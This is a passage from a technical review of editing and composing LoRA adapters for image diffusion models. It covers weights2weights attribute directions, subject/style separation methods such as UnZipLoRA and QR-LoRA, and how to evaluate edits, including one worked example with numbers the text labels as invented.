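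Drawing each number of a code independently produced nearly the same average-looking person every time. Drawing coefficients along 256 principal components of the codes, as weights2weights does with raw adapters, gave clearly different, realistic-looking people, even though these components account for only 40.9 per cent of the variation among codes. The first ten account for 11.9 per cent. The variation is somewhat concentrated, since 256 components would hold only 4.5 per cent if it were spread evenly over every direction that 5,734 codes can span. Some of the variation outside these components may be differences between training runs that hardly affect the face.

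For editing, Grävinghoff and colleagues fit an attribute direction $v$ by ridge regression, which adds a penalty for long vectors:

$$v=\arg\min_{u}\ \lVert Z_cu-y_c\rVert_2^2+\kappa\lVert u\rVert_2^2$$

$Z_c$ holds the centred codes, one per row, $y_c$ the centred labels, and $\kappa=1$. In terms of the principal components of the codes, the weight is

$$w_k=\frac{N\,p(1-p)\,(\mu_k^+-\mu_k^-)}{N\lambda_k+\kappa},$$

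where $N$ is the number of adapters. Weights2weights keeps 1,000 components at full weight and drops the rest, while ridge regression gradually reduces the weight of components with little variation. The penalty was small here. With 79,872 numbers per code and only 5,734 adapters, the fit still reproduced the training labels, and many other directions would have fitted them equally well.

Edits worked about equally well on the codes and directly on the adapters. Bald people make up only 2.5 per cent of the collection, yet in both spaces the "bald" direction moved a hairline back smoothly until the head was bald. With codes, the directions for "male" and "eyeglasses" also worked well, "gray hair" had a milder effect, and "oval face" barely changed anything. The directions that edited better were also better at ranking held-out adapters with the attribute above those without it. Grävinghoff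 and colleagues conclude that editing doesn't require the autoencoder.

### How much noise an adapter can take

The autoencoder's clearest advantage appeared when the researchers added random noise. They perturbed each space in proportion to its own overall spread $\hat\sigma$:

$$\theta'=\theta+a\,\hat\sigma_\theta\,\varepsilon,\qquad z'=z+a\,\hat\sigma_z\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

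Here $z$ is an adapter's code and $a$ is the noise level. At $a = 0.5$, people remained broadly recognisable in both spaces. At $a = 0.75$, most raw adapters produced only texture instead of faces, while the perturbed codes still gave clearly recognisable people. At $a = 1.0$, the raw adapters produced noise and the codes mostly produced a different or distorted face.

Adding random noise is a harsher test of the raw weights than of the linear space that weights2weights uses. The noise spreads over all 99,648 parameters, so only about 1 per cent of its squared length lies within any given 1,000 dimensions, and about 10 per cent within 10,000. Most of it changes the adapter in directions in which real adapters hardly differ. Weights2weights also makes large random changes when it samples a new person, but only along the principal components, and these changes produce valid faces. A fairer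 test would project the noisy adapter back onto the first 10,000 components before generating pictures. The paper doesn't include this test, so its result shows that the code tolerates more noise than the raw weights do, but not that it tolerates more than the linear space does.

The autoencoder also changes an adapter before any edit. The LPIPS distance between pictures from the original and rebuilt adapters averages 0.22. In the tests by Dravid and colleagues, the "narrow eyes" edit had an LPIPS of 0.19. The two papers used different prompts, but for a subtle edit, encoding and decoding the adapter may alter the picture more than the edit does. Further passes through the autoencoder add less change. In a separate test, the distance was 0.23 after one pass and 0.36 after ten, with the person still recognisable. Decoding the code with and without the edit and adding only the difference to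 the original adapter might avoid most of the loss, but the paper doesn't try this.

A second advantage is that one autoencoder can process adapters of different ranks. Grävinghoff and colleagues trained some rank-2 adapters themselves and reserved enough space for each matrix to hold either rank. The autoencoder trained on both ranks rebuilt rank-1 adapters with an LPIPS of 0.29 and rank-2 adapters with 0.35.

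### When the same person appears in training and test data

The collection contains 64,974 adapters but, as Grävinghoff and colleagues point out, only 9,256 people, with a median of six adapters per person. They divided the adapters at random into training and test sets without keeping each person's adapters together, so a direction may score well on the test set partly because the training set included the same people. They acknowledge that this makes their held-out scores too optimistic.

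Each person has seven adapters on average, and the training set contains about 8.8 per cent of the collection. If the researchers sampled at random, a test adapter for a person with seven adapters has a probability of $1-0.912^6\approx0.43$ of showing the same person as at least one training adapter. More than half of such test adapters would therefore show new people, so the scores are probably inflated but not meaningless. Splitting the full collection at random in the same proportions, with 70 per cent for training, would raise the probability to over 0.999.

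The overlap affects some attributes more than others. A person's face shape or gender label rarely changes between photographs, so recognising the person is enough to predict it, but the same person may wear glasses in only some photographs. This makes it harder to relate test scores to edit quality, because the score for "male" may depend more on recognising familiar people than the score for "eyeglasses" does. However, two adapters for the same celebrity come from different photographs and may be quite different.

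Repeated people also reduce the number of independent examples. For an attribute that stays the same across a person's photographs, the collection provides about 9,000, not 65,000. If 2.5 per cent of the people are bald, the "bald" direction depends on about 230 bald people, and only about 140 of the 5,734 adapters used to train the autoencoder represent bald people.

Dravid and colleagues avoid the problem in their edit tests because they removed every adapter of the 100 test celebrities. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) also avoids it because it has only one adapter per celebrity. They trained 10,177 rank-8 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, each on 21 CelebA photographs of one person, and predicted the 40 attributes from the weights. The average AUROC was 0.896 on people absent from training, and 0.892 when they applied the same predictor to adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. So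 the weights contain attribute information that carries over to new people, although *W2T* only predicts attributes and doesn't edit them.

### Labels that record opinions

A direction can only be as well defined as the labels it is fitted to. Glasses are either in the photograph or not, but "chubby", "narrow eyes" and "big lips" depend on what an annotator considers normal. Two of the three attributes in the main weights2weights test are subjective in this way. Grävinghoff and colleagues warn that fitting a direction to such a label turns a cultural judgment into a scale that users can apply to anyone's face.

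The error rates of ordinary image classifiers suggest that people apply some of these labels less consistently than others. In figures that Han, Neri and colleagues cite for comparison, the best classifier agreed with the CelebA label in 98.8 per cent of cases for "male" but only 73.1 per cent for "big lips", even though it had the photograph as input. Some of the disagreement may come from classifier errors, but inconsistent labelling also limits any classifier's accuracy.

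Random disagreement between annotators mostly adds noise, which a large collection can average out, but a bias they share would remain. If annotators called women chubby at a lower weight than men, part of the "chubby" direction would describe gender. Adding more adapters with the same labels would only make the estimate of that biased direction more precise. The CLIP score might not reveal the bias, because CLIP learned from captions written by people who may share it.

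The labels also describe the original photograph, while the adapter learned from synthetic pictures. If the generator dropped a necklace or smoothed away wrinkles, the label is wrong for that adapter. Some attributes are missing from the labels. For example, no adapter is labelled "wearing hat", so the labels cannot provide a hat direction.

The faces in the collection are synthetic, but inversion also works on photographs of real people. Grävinghoff and colleagues note that someone could combine it with attribute directions to change a real person's apparent age or gender while keeping them recognisable. They argue that anyone who makes an adapter of a real person should get that person's consent first.

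### Higher ranks and newer base models

Weights2weights concatenates the entries of $A$ and $B$, so above rank 1 it is affected by the ambiguity of the factors. On the rank-8 adapters of Han, Neri and colleagues, an ordinary network that used the raw entries had an AUROC of 0.516, barely better than guessing, while two methods that remove the ambiguity reached about 0.895. Training settings also varied between those adapters, but that affected all the methods equally.

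Their own method uses singular components, which work for prediction but are awkward for editing because the components of different adapters don't correspond to each other. Putterman and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to pick one adapter as a template and rotate the factors of every other adapter to match it as closely as possible. This removes differences due to rotation, but not those due to other ways of mixing the rows of $A$.

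One could also avoid the factors altogether. Ridge regression can express a direction as a weighted sum of the training examples, and finding the weights requires only the inner products between examples. For two weight changes, these are cheap to compute from the thin matrices:

$$\langle B_1A_1,\,B_2A_2\rangle=\mathrm{tr}\!\left[(B_1^{T}B_2)(A_2A_1^{T})\right]$$

Both matrices in parentheses are small, and any mixing of the factors cancels. The resulting direction would be a sum of thousands of weight changes, so somebody would have to reduce it to a low rank before sharing it. None of these papers tests this approach for editing.

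*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) provides evidence that SDXL adapters for different styles lie close to one shared low-rank space. It builds the space from public adapters, then rebuilds an adapter that was not among them by projecting it onto the space. The rebuilt adapter's pictures looked similar to the original's and had slightly higher CLIP scores. The paper suggests that the projection may improve the scores by removing noise. It may also do so by bringing the model closer to its base, which follows prompts well. The experiment tests compression and doesn't look for attribute directions.

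Manor, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *Spanning the Visual Analogy Space with a Weight Basis of LoRAs*, developed the idea for FLUX.1-Kontext, a recent model that edits pictures according to instructions. They criticise weights2weights for needing 65,000 separate training runs, and instead train 32 rank-4 adapters together. The user supplies a pair of pictures that shows a change, such as a man without and with a hat, and a third picture to change in the same way. A small network compares the three pictures with a learned key for each adapter and computes the mixture:

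$$\Delta W=\sum_{i=1}^{32}e_i\,B_iA_i,\qquad e=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $q$ is a vector of length $d$ computed from the three pictures, and $K$ contains the keys. Each adapted matrix has its own set of 32 adapters and its own mixture. Producing a picture takes 33.4 seconds with the mixture, compared with 32.4 seconds with a single rank-128 adapter. Manor and colleagues report that the mixture handles unfamiliar changes better than single-adapter methods.

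This system, however, changes one picture at a time and doesn't produce an edited model of a person. The softmax makes all the coefficients positive and sum to one, so a user can't reverse an edit by choosing a negative strength, as they can with $\theta+s\,n$. Neither of these follow-ups provides labelled attribute directions for personalised faces on SDXL or FLUX.

Getting such directions would require training a new collection of adapters. Dravid and colleagues measured 220 seconds per adapter, so training 65,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would take about 4,000 hours on an A100. Duszenko and Bielak trained 100,000 adapters in 2,096 hours, but they used only 200 training steps for each and no prior-preservation loss. Adapters for a larger model such as SDXL or FLUX would take longer.

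## Training adapters whose parts can be adjusted separately

Someone who hasn't fine-tuned yet can plan for later edits by training the parts of an adapter separately. Ordinary training rewards the model for reproducing the whole picture, so an adapter trained on a watercolour of a microscope stores the microscope, the brushwork and the background in one weight change. Splitting that change into singular directions afterwards may not separate them, because each direction can mix several.

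### Separate blocks and separate outputs

The first methods appeared in 2023 and 2024 and were mostly for SDXL. B-LoRA trains only two blocks of the U-Net, one that mainly affects content and one that mainly affects style. Researchers can find such blocks by giving one block a different prompt from the rest and seeing what changes in the picture. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) uses this test to look for blocks that control the background separately from the subject, with prompts that differ only in specifying a "plain" or a "complex" background.

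With B-LoRA, an owner can delete or rescale the content part or the style part, or combine the content of one image with the style of another, without further training. Changing one part doesn't change the other part's weights, but each block's output passes through later blocks, so the effects on the picture can still mix. Confining content to one block also loses information. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2024) found in *UnZipLoRA* that B-LoRA's subjects often kept traces of the original style and background, and that it treated a balloon's colour as part of the style.

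*ConsisLoRA* (2025) builds on B-LoRA but trains the content adapter first, then the style adapter with the content fixed, so the second only has to learn what is missing. *SplitFlux* (2025) separates content and style on FLUX, which lacks SDXL's blocks. It reports combining the two better than B-LoRA and UnZipLoRA do, although its preference study used Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images, instead of people.

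ZipLoRA starts from a subject adapter and a style adapter that already exist. It learns a coefficient for each column of both weight changes and merges them:

$$\Delta W=m_c\otimes\Delta W_c+m_s\otimes\Delta W_s$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies each column by its coefficient, and training discourages $m_c$ and $m_s$ from overlapping. The owner can use adapters trained by other people, but every new pair needs its own training run, so covering every combination of ten subjects and ten styles would take a hundred runs.

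Liu and colleagues' UnZipLoRA does the reverse and splits a single image into a subject adapter and a style adapter. Both adapters have to be active during training, because the image contains both the subject and the style. If they received the same prompt, the subject adapter would also respond to the style words. UnZipLoRA therefore gives each adapter its own words when it computes the keys and values of cross-attention:

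$$K=W_0\,x+m_c\odot(\Delta W_c\,x_c)+m_s\odot(\Delta W_s\,x_s)$$

The base matrix $W_0$ receives the full prompt $x$, such as "a [V] microscope in watercolour style", while $x_c$ contains only the subject words and $x_s$ only the style words. The masks $m_c$ and $m_s$ determine which entries of the output each adapter may change. Each mask starts with the 10 per cent of entries that matter most to its adapter and gains another 10 per cent every 200 steps, up to 30 per cent. An extra loss term penalises overlap between the two masks. Some blocks are exempt from the subject mask, and others from the style mask.

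Liu and colleagues added these three measures one at a time and asked 34 people to compare each version with the previous one. The table gives the percentage who preferred the newer version.

| Measure added | Subject alone | Style alone | Both in a new scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 91.67 | 12.35 | 92.80 |
| Masks | 55.74 | 39.51 | 93.64 |
| Exempt blocks | 55.36 | 86.42 | 61.90 |

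With separate prompts, the model could draw the subject without its style, but the style adapter became much worse. The masks made it slightly worse still, and the exempt blocks recovered at least some of the loss. These comparisons don't show whether the final style adapter is better than the ordinary one used at the start.

The masks' large benefit for combined pictures is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues also made adapters' outputs perpendicular, by applying random masks with no entries in common to finished adapters, and it hardly helped. UnZipLoRA instead chooses the entries by importance and trains the adapters with the masks in place. It also limits each adapter to 30 per cent of the entries, and that limit alone may have reduced overfitting. Zhang and colleagues found that the subject or style stayed recognisable even with 90 per cent of an adapter's entries randomly deleted,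 though picture quality fell noticeably.

In the main user study, people preferred UnZipLoRA to B-LoRA in 62.74 per cent of comparisons for separating subject and style, and in 77.14 per cent for new scenes that used both. The automatic scores were much closer, for example 0.349 against 0.337 for likeness to the subject. A user can apply the subject or style adapter alone, add the two together, or add a subject adapter from one image to a style adapter from another. UnZipLoRA fails when the style distorts shapes. In one example, a bear from an abstract picture kept its unnatural shape after the style was removed.

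### Fixed input directions in QR-LoRA

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *QR-LoRA*, start from two images, one for content and one for style, and train an adapter on each. Their method changes the form of the adapter so that the two can be added with less overlap. It begins with a singular value decomposition of each base matrix $W$ and puts the $r$ largest components into a core:

$$W=W_{\text{comp}}+W_{\text{core}},\qquad W_{\text{core}}=U_r\Sigma_rV_r^{T}$$

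QR decomposition writes a matrix as the product of a matrix with perpendicular unit columns and an upper triangular one. Yang and colleagues apply it to $V_r\Sigma_r=QR_s$ and set $R=R_sU_r^{T}$, so that $W_{\text{core}}^{T}=QR$. The adapted matrix is then

$$W'=W_{\text{comp}}+\left(Q(R+\Delta R)\right)^{T}.$$

$W_{\text{comp}}$, $Q$ and $R$ stay frozen. Training changes only $\Delta R$, which starts at zero. Multiplying out gives a simpler form:

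$$W'=W+\Delta R^{T}Q^{T}$$

So $R$ drops out, and the result is a LoRA adapter in which $B=\Delta R^{T}$ is trained and $A=Q^{T}$ is fixed. For a square matrix, this halves the number of trained values. The QR step isn't essential either, because the columns of $V_r\Sigma_r$ are already perpendicular. $Q$ therefore contains the base matrix's $r$ leading right singular vectors, up to their signs.

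To combine content and style, the user adds the two updates with adjustable strengths:

$$\Delta R_{cs}=\lambda_c\,\Delta R_c+\lambda_s\,\Delta R_s$$

Both updates respond to the same input directions, those in $Q$, so any separation has to come from their outputs. The earlier *Customizing Text-to-Image Models with a Single Image Pair* (2024) also fixed $A$ and trained only $B$, but gave the content and style adapters perpendicular input directions, which reduced visual artefacts.

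*Appendix of QR-LoRA* (2025) argues that training for content and training for style push the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, and that projecting the gradients onto $Q$ preserves and strengthens this. But perpendicular columns in $Q$ do not make two updates perpendicular to each other:

$$\langle\Delta R_c^{T}Q^{T},\,\Delta R_s^{T}Q^{T}\rangle=\langle\Delta R_c,\,\Delta R_s\rangle$$

If both images led to the same $\Delta R$, the overlap would be complete. The appendix is also wrong that the projections of a random vector onto perpendicular directions are always uncorrelated. For example, a vector that is $(1,1)$ half the time and $(-1,-1)$ the other half has perfectly correlated coordinates. The evidence for less overlap therefore comes from measurements.

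Yang and colleagues trained SDXL adapters on 27 pairs of images and computed the cosine between the two adapters' matrices in every layer. For $\Delta R$, the average over layers was close to zero. They report that the largest value was always below 0.2, but their appendix table has four pairs above that, up to 0.254. The largest value in any layer, averaged over the pairs, was 0.17 for $\Delta R$ and 0.24 for the $B$ matrices of ordinary adapters.

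The $A$ matrices of ordinary adapters had cosine similarities of at least 0.77 with each other, which Yang and colleagues treat as a sign of entanglement. More likely, both adapters started from the same random values of $A$ and training barely changed them. By Yang and colleagues' standard, QR-LoRA would be even more entangled, because its $Q$ is identical for every adapter. When two adapters have nearly the same $A$, the overlap between their weight changes is roughly the overlap between their $B$ matrices. QR-LoRA therefore separates the weight changes only slightly better than ordinary adapters do.

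### Tests on SDXL, SD3 and FLUX.1-dev

Yang and colleagues trained each rank-64 adapter on one image for 500 steps, which took about 20 minutes on an A800 graphics processor. The initial decomposition added one minute for SDXL, two for SD3 and five for FLUX.1-dev. They then generated pictures that combined a content image with a style image, and measured how similar the pictures were to each of the two. They also asked 47 people to rate the pictures from 0 to 5.

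| Base model | Method | Style, DINO | Content, DINO | Style, CLIP | Content, CLIP | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | ZipLoRA | 0.686 | 0.712 | 0.686 | 0.668 | 3.13 |
| | B-LoRA | 0.689 | 0.740 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 3.34 |
| | StyleAligned | 0.651 | 0.758 | 0.658 | 0.662 | 3.67 |
| | QR-LoRA | 0.694 | 0.776 | 0.707 | 0.709 | 4.07 |
| SD3 | Ordinary adapters, added | 0.675 | 0.673 | 0.652 | 0.771 | 2.93 |
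| | QR-LoRA | 0.711 | 0.690 | 0.703 | 0.792 | 4.14 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Ordinary adapters, added | 0.723 | 0.654 | 0.641 | 0.677 | 2.86 |
| | QR-LoRA | 0.744 | 0.687 | 0.690 | 0.709 | 3.96 |

StyleAligned is a style-transfer method. QR-LoRA has the highest value in every column for every model, but some margins mean little. On SDXL, its DINO style score is 0.005 above B-LoRA's, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 and a test set of 64 pictures. The ratings differ more clearly, by over a point on SD3 and FLUX.1-dev.

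On SDXL, the table has no result for adding ordinary adapters together, and the ZipLoRA figures come from an unofficial version of its code. On SD3 and FLUX.1-dev, QR-LoRA differs from the ordinary adapters both in keeping $A$ fixed and in building it from the base model's singular vectors. Testing a fixed random $A$ would show whether the singular vectors matter.

None of these scores measures whether the owner can change one part without changing the other. Yang and colleagues varied $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_s$ between 0.5 and 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and showed smooth changes in example pictures for all 36 combinations. They did not measure whether the content stayed the same as $\lambda_s$ changed, and they note that users can scale any LoRA adapter in this way. QR-LoRA also doesn't stop the content adapter from learning the content image's own style and background, so UnZipLoRA better suits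 an owner with only one image.

Fixing $Q$ limits which inputs the adapter can act on, because an input perpendicular to all $r$ directions produces no change. On SDXL, the adapters modify only self-attention, where the prompt has no direct effect, so they may alter pictures whose prompts don't contain the trigger word.

Fixing $Q$ also removes the ambiguity in the factors of adapters above rank 1, because each weight change then has exactly one $\Delta R$. Although the paper doesn't test this, someone could therefore train a collection of rank-64 face adapters in this form and look for attribute directions in it, as Dravid and colleagues did with rank-1 adapters.

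### Removing part of the base model's output

Kumar, Anwer and colleagues (2025), in *DEFT*, split the update into a removal and an addition:

$$W'=W-PP^{T}W+PR$$

If $P$ has perpendicular unit columns, $PP^{T}W$ is the part of the base layer's output that lies in the directions of $P$. DEFT removes this part and writes $PR$ in its place. (Both matrices are trained, and this $R$ is unrelated to QR-LoRA's.) The formula can be rearranged:

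$$\Delta W=P\,(R-P^{T}W)$$

The resulting weight change therefore has rank at most $r$, so the owner can save it as a LoRA file. An owner who keeps $P$ and $R$ could scale the removal and the addition separately to restore some of the base model's behavior. The published formula applies both at full strength, so whether partial removal gives useful pictures is an open question.

On SDXL, with 150 subjects and eight prompts each, DEFT scored 0.361 on text match, compared with 0.341 for LoRA and 0.354 for PaRa, which only removes directions from the weights. DEFT's higher score may mean that it follows prompts better, or only that it learned less about the subject. The score doesn't measure how well DEFT separates a subject from its style.

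### Storing a concept as a few atoms

The parts so far are whole adapters. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning of Transformers for Generative Tasks*, divide a learned concept into much smaller pieces. They leave the base model unchanged and add a sparse sum to the output of its attention layers:

$$\Delta O=\sigma\!\left(\mathcal{A}XW_s\right)D$$

Each row of $D$ is an atom, a direction in activation space. $X$ holds the layer's input and $\mathcal{A}$ its attention weights. The trained matrix $W_s$ turns these into a coefficient for every atom at every position in the picture, and $\sigma$ sets most of the coefficients to zero. The atoms produce the adapter's whole change to the layer's output, so deleting an atom removes exactly what it contributed to that layer. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary, by contrast, describes activations after training and leaves some of them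 unexplained.

Chen and colleagues showed how this works in a small experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a network to remove noise from images of the digits 5 to 9, then fine-tuned it on the digit 3 with 100 atoms in each of two layers. Twelve atoms were enough to turn an 8 into a 3. Each affected a different part of the digit, and together they strengthened the strokes of the 3 and weakened the rest of the 8.

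The experiments on real pictures used PixArt-Σ, a diffusion model built on a transformer. After fine-tuning on a single image, about 40 atoms reproduced the concept, and four preserved its core, including pose and colour. With fewer atoms active, the picture also followed a changed prompt more freely. An owner can change the number of active atoms after training. However, these tests kept or dropped atoms by importance and did not identify one for the wallpaper or the dog's collar, so only the digit experiment shows what single atoms do.

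Chen and colleagues also trained the model on 30 subjects and tested each with 25 prompts. The density is the share of nonzero coefficients.

| Method | Match to prompt | Variety | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.218 | 4.707 | 0.711 |
| Atoms, density 0.02 | 0.235 | 5.205 | 0.702 |
| Atoms, density 0.04 | 0.231 | 5.172 | 0.713 |

With 256 atoms per layer, these densities correspond to about 5 and 10 active atoms per position. At the higher density, the sparse method had about the same likeness score as LoRA and did better on both other scores. However, it trains about 17 million values, compared with about 4 million for the LoRA adapters.

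Very small dictionaries reproduce the subject poorly. At a density of 0.01, likeness rose from 0.547 with 16 atoms to 0.692 with 2,048, while variety fell from 5.867 to 3.525. The average number of active atoms per position also rose, from less than one to about 20, so the gain in likeness may not come from the larger dictionary itself. As with TopKLoRA, the owner can't merge the change into the base weights.

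### Weighting several adapters by the prompt

An owner who has separate adapters for a person, an outfit and a style can also leave them unmerged and combine their effects while the model generates a picture. Tsoumplekas, Bounareli and Argyriou (2026), in *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting*, calculate from the prompt how much influence each adapter should have. One version removes an adapter's trigger words from the prompt and measures how far the text encoder's vector moves:

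$$m_i=1-\cos(c,c_{-i}),\qquad w_i=\frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Here $c$ is the vector for the full prompt, and $c_{-i}$ is the vector for the prompt without adapter $i$'s trigger words. The other version sets $m_i$ to the cosine between $c$ and the vector for those trigger words alone. This can give nearly equal weights, as when cosines of 0.8 and 0.7 become weights of 0.53 and 0.47.

W-Composite runs the model with each adapter at every denoising step and takes the weighted average of the noise predictions. W-Switch uses one adapter per step and divides the steps between them according to the weights. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and a cycle of 12 steps, one adapter would be active for nine steps and the other for three. W-Switch needs less computation than W-Composite, but the subject's adapter is off for some steps.

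Tsoumplekas and colleagues report better picture quality and likeness than earlier methods of this kind on an existing set of test adapters for Stable Diffusion. Neither version needs training, and an owner could replace the calculated weights with their own. But the weights add up to one, so strengthening the style adapter weakens the person adapter, which plain addition can leave at full strength. Longer trigger phrases also tend to get more weight. Tsoumplekas and colleagues consider this desirable because people usually describe important things in more detail, but it could favour an adapter whose trainer chose a long phrase.

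Keeping adapters perpendicular may matter more for tasks other than combining a subject with a style. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) merged adapters for eight image-recognition tasks and found that accuracy dropped significantly when the adapters were less perpendicular. In such tests, each picture usually belongs to one task, so the other adapters only need to not interfere. A subject and a style have to act on the same picture, which may be why Zhang and colleagues saw so little benefit from perpendicular adapters.

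### Separating during training or afterwards

Training an adapter with separately adjustable parts requires the training images, so someone who downloads an adapter without them can only try to separate it afterwards. For an owner with one image for the subject and another for the style, training two ordinary adapters is simplest, but tests on SD3 and FLUX.1-dev suggest that QR-LoRA combines subject and style better. These adapters are still ordinary weight changes, so the owner can also decompose them later or add a slider.

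But an owner has to decide before training what to separate, and these methods mostly separate subject from style. Controlling age or a beard still requires a slider or a collection of labelled adapters. The background is easier to handle by varying it in the training photographs and describing it in the captions.

It isn't clear how much better it works to separate the parts during training than to edit an ordinary adapter afterwards, because these papers compare their methods only with one another or with adding whole adapters. Researchers could test this directly by training an ordinary adapter and an UnZipLoRA pair on the same watercolour. They would remove the style by deleting singular components from the ordinary adapter and leaving out the pair's style adapter, then compare how well the subject survived in each case.

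## Checking that an edit did what was intended

Deleting a singular component, attaching a slider and adding a weights2weights direction all change a model's weights, so an owner can check all three with the same test. The test compares pictures from the original and edited models, made with the same prompts and starting noise. Twenty prompts with ten noise seeds each give 200 pictures per model. The owner should set aside a second list of prompts and seeds until after choosing the edit strength, because the strength that looked best on one list will usually do slightly worse on another.

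### Four sets of pictures

The base, fine-tuned and edited models each generate images of the subject from the same prompts, such as "a photo of [V] man in a park". The fine-tuned and edited models must also generate images from prompts that omit the subject, such as "a photo of a man in a park" or "a street at night", so that their results can be compared. These subject-free prompts should cover things both related and unrelated to the subject, and words found by DriftScope can supplement them.

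| Comparison | Prompts | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Base and fine-tuned | With the subject | What the fine-tuning added |
| Fine-tuned and edited | With the subject | The edit's effect on the subject and its surroundings |
| Fine-tuned and edited | Without the subject | The edit's effect on everything else |

Comparing the edited model with the base model would mix the effects of the edit with those of fine-tuning. If other men now have beards in its images, the fine-tuning may have caused that before the edit.

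The owner repeats the edited sets at zero strength and at several positive and negative strengths. At zero, the pictures should match the fine-tuned model's exactly, so this setting also tests the editing code. Negative strengths help distinguish entanglement from general damage. If a beard direction also includes some grey hair, a positive strength should add grey hair and a negative one should remove it. If faces become distorted at both extremes of strength, the edit has probably moved the weights too far.

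### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They describe a beard edit on a model personalised on one man, with 200 pictures for each percentage.

| Edit strength | Subject has a beard | Identity match | Subject has grey hair | Other men have beards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 95 | 5 | 27 |
| 0 | 10 | 96 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 95 | 14 | 32 |
| 1 | 74 | 93 | 21 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 90 | 78 | 30 | 46 |
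| 2 | 94 | 51 | 41 | 60 |

The identity match is the percentage of pictures whose face is similar enough to the subject's reference photographs to count as the same person. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) uses such a rate alongside the average similarity, because an average doesn't show how reliably individual pictures keep the identity. An average of 0.6 could come from 200 pictures at 0.6, or from 100 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.3, and the 100 at 0.3 may show someone else.

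If the owner decided beforehand to accept a drop of at most five points in identity match, strength 1 is the highest tested value that qualifies. Increasing the strength from 1 to 1.5 would raise the share of images with beards by 16 points but lower identity match by 15.

The beard itself cannot explain most of the identity loss at high strengths. The beard score rises by 64 points between strengths 0 and 1 while the identity match falls by 3, but between 1.5 and 2 the beard score rises by only 4 points and the identity match falls by 27.

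Grey hair rises from 8 to 21 per cent at strength 1, which is 26 more pictures out of 200. Because the seeds are the same, the owner can compare the pictures in pairs. If the man turned grey in 29 pairs and stopped being grey in 3, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Counting pairs also reveals changes that cancel out in the percentages, such as 20 gains and 20 losses.

If an edit that adds a beard also turns the hair grey, the cause may be an association the fine-tuned model already had, rather than the direction. To check, the owner can prompt the unedited model with "a bearded [V] man" and count the pictures with grey hair. If grey hair is as common in these as in the edited model's pictures, the association was there before the edit.

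A second direction can correct an unwanted side effect. Suppose an edit meant to add beards also adds 13 points of grey hair, and strength 1 along a grey-hair direction adds 52 points of grey hair and 4 points of beards. Moving −0.25 along the grey-hair direction should cancel the 13 points and remove only one point of beards. This calculation assumes that the two directions' effects add up, so the owner has to generate the pictures again to check.

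### Measuring the attribute

Counting how many pictures show a beard requires a way to recognise beards. In *Mitigating the Impact of Attribute Editing on Face Recognition*, Banerjee, Mullangi and colleagues (2024) personalised Stable Diffusion 1.5 on individual people and edited 26 attributes. To check each edit, they asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person has black hair. An owner who uses this method should first check some of the answers against the pictures.

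Papers more often use the CLIP score, though it is weak on fine facial detail. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) points out that the score can also miss when an attribute ends up on the wrong object. An edit meant to give the subject a beard could therefore count as a success even if the beard appears on the man next to them.

In *Balancing Preservation and Modification*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested several measures against human judgment. People rated edited photographs from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked how often each measure ranked two edits in the same order as people did. In a second test, they checked how often each measure ranked a good edit above both the original photograph with added noise and a new picture generated from the instruction alone. All figures are percentages.

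| Measure | Agreement on local edits | Agreement on global edits | Chose the good edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 68.3 | 69.0 | 0 |
| CLIP score | 45.2 | 81.7 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 73.0 | 78 |
| BPM | 79.9 | 82.9 | 87 |

The noisy original always got the better LPIPS score, and the new picture got the better CLIP score 83 per cent of the time. BPM, the researchers' own measure, locates the region to be edited and scores it separately from the rest. The edits included adding, removing and recolouring objects, so the percentages could differ for faces. But the CLIP score did worse than guessing on local changes, and a beard is one.

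Directional CLIP similarity is a better use of the same network. *FlowSlider* (2026) defines it as the cosine between the change in the picture's CLIP vector and the change in the text's:

$$\text{CLIP-dir}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{img}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{txt}}}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_{\text{txt}}\rVert}$$

Li and colleagues applied the directional and plain scores to the edited region only. The directional score matched people's judgements in 58 to 67 per cent of cases, and the plain score did in 48 to 64 per cent. However, the directional score is a cosine, so it ignores the size of the change, and faint stubble could score as high as a full beard.

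### Measuring what should stay the same

LPIPS averages differences over the whole picture, both intended and unintended. Suppose an edit adds a beard that covers a tenth of the picture, with a local difference of 0.6 there and 0.02 everywhere else. The score is $0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.02=0.078$. An edit that adds no beard but changes every part of the picture by 0.078 gets the same score. Averaging only outside the beard region gives 0.02 for the first edit and 0.078 for the second. Without a mask for that region, two methods can be compared more fairly at strengths that produce beards in equally many pictures.

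Face similarity is harder to interpret because a successful edit can lower it. Banerjee, Aggarwal and Ross (2022), in *Can GAN-induced Attribute Manipulations Impact Face Recognition?*, edited 2,641 celebrity photographs with two older editors, AttGAN and STGAN. They set the face-recognition network ArcFace to accept 1 per cent of pairs that showed different people. It then failed to match 25 per cent of unedited pairs that showed the same person. This failure rate rose to 98 per cent when AttGAN added glasses, but only to 31 per cent when STGAN added them. The 98 per cent figure is therefore probably due more to how AttGAN drew the glasses than to the glasses themselves.

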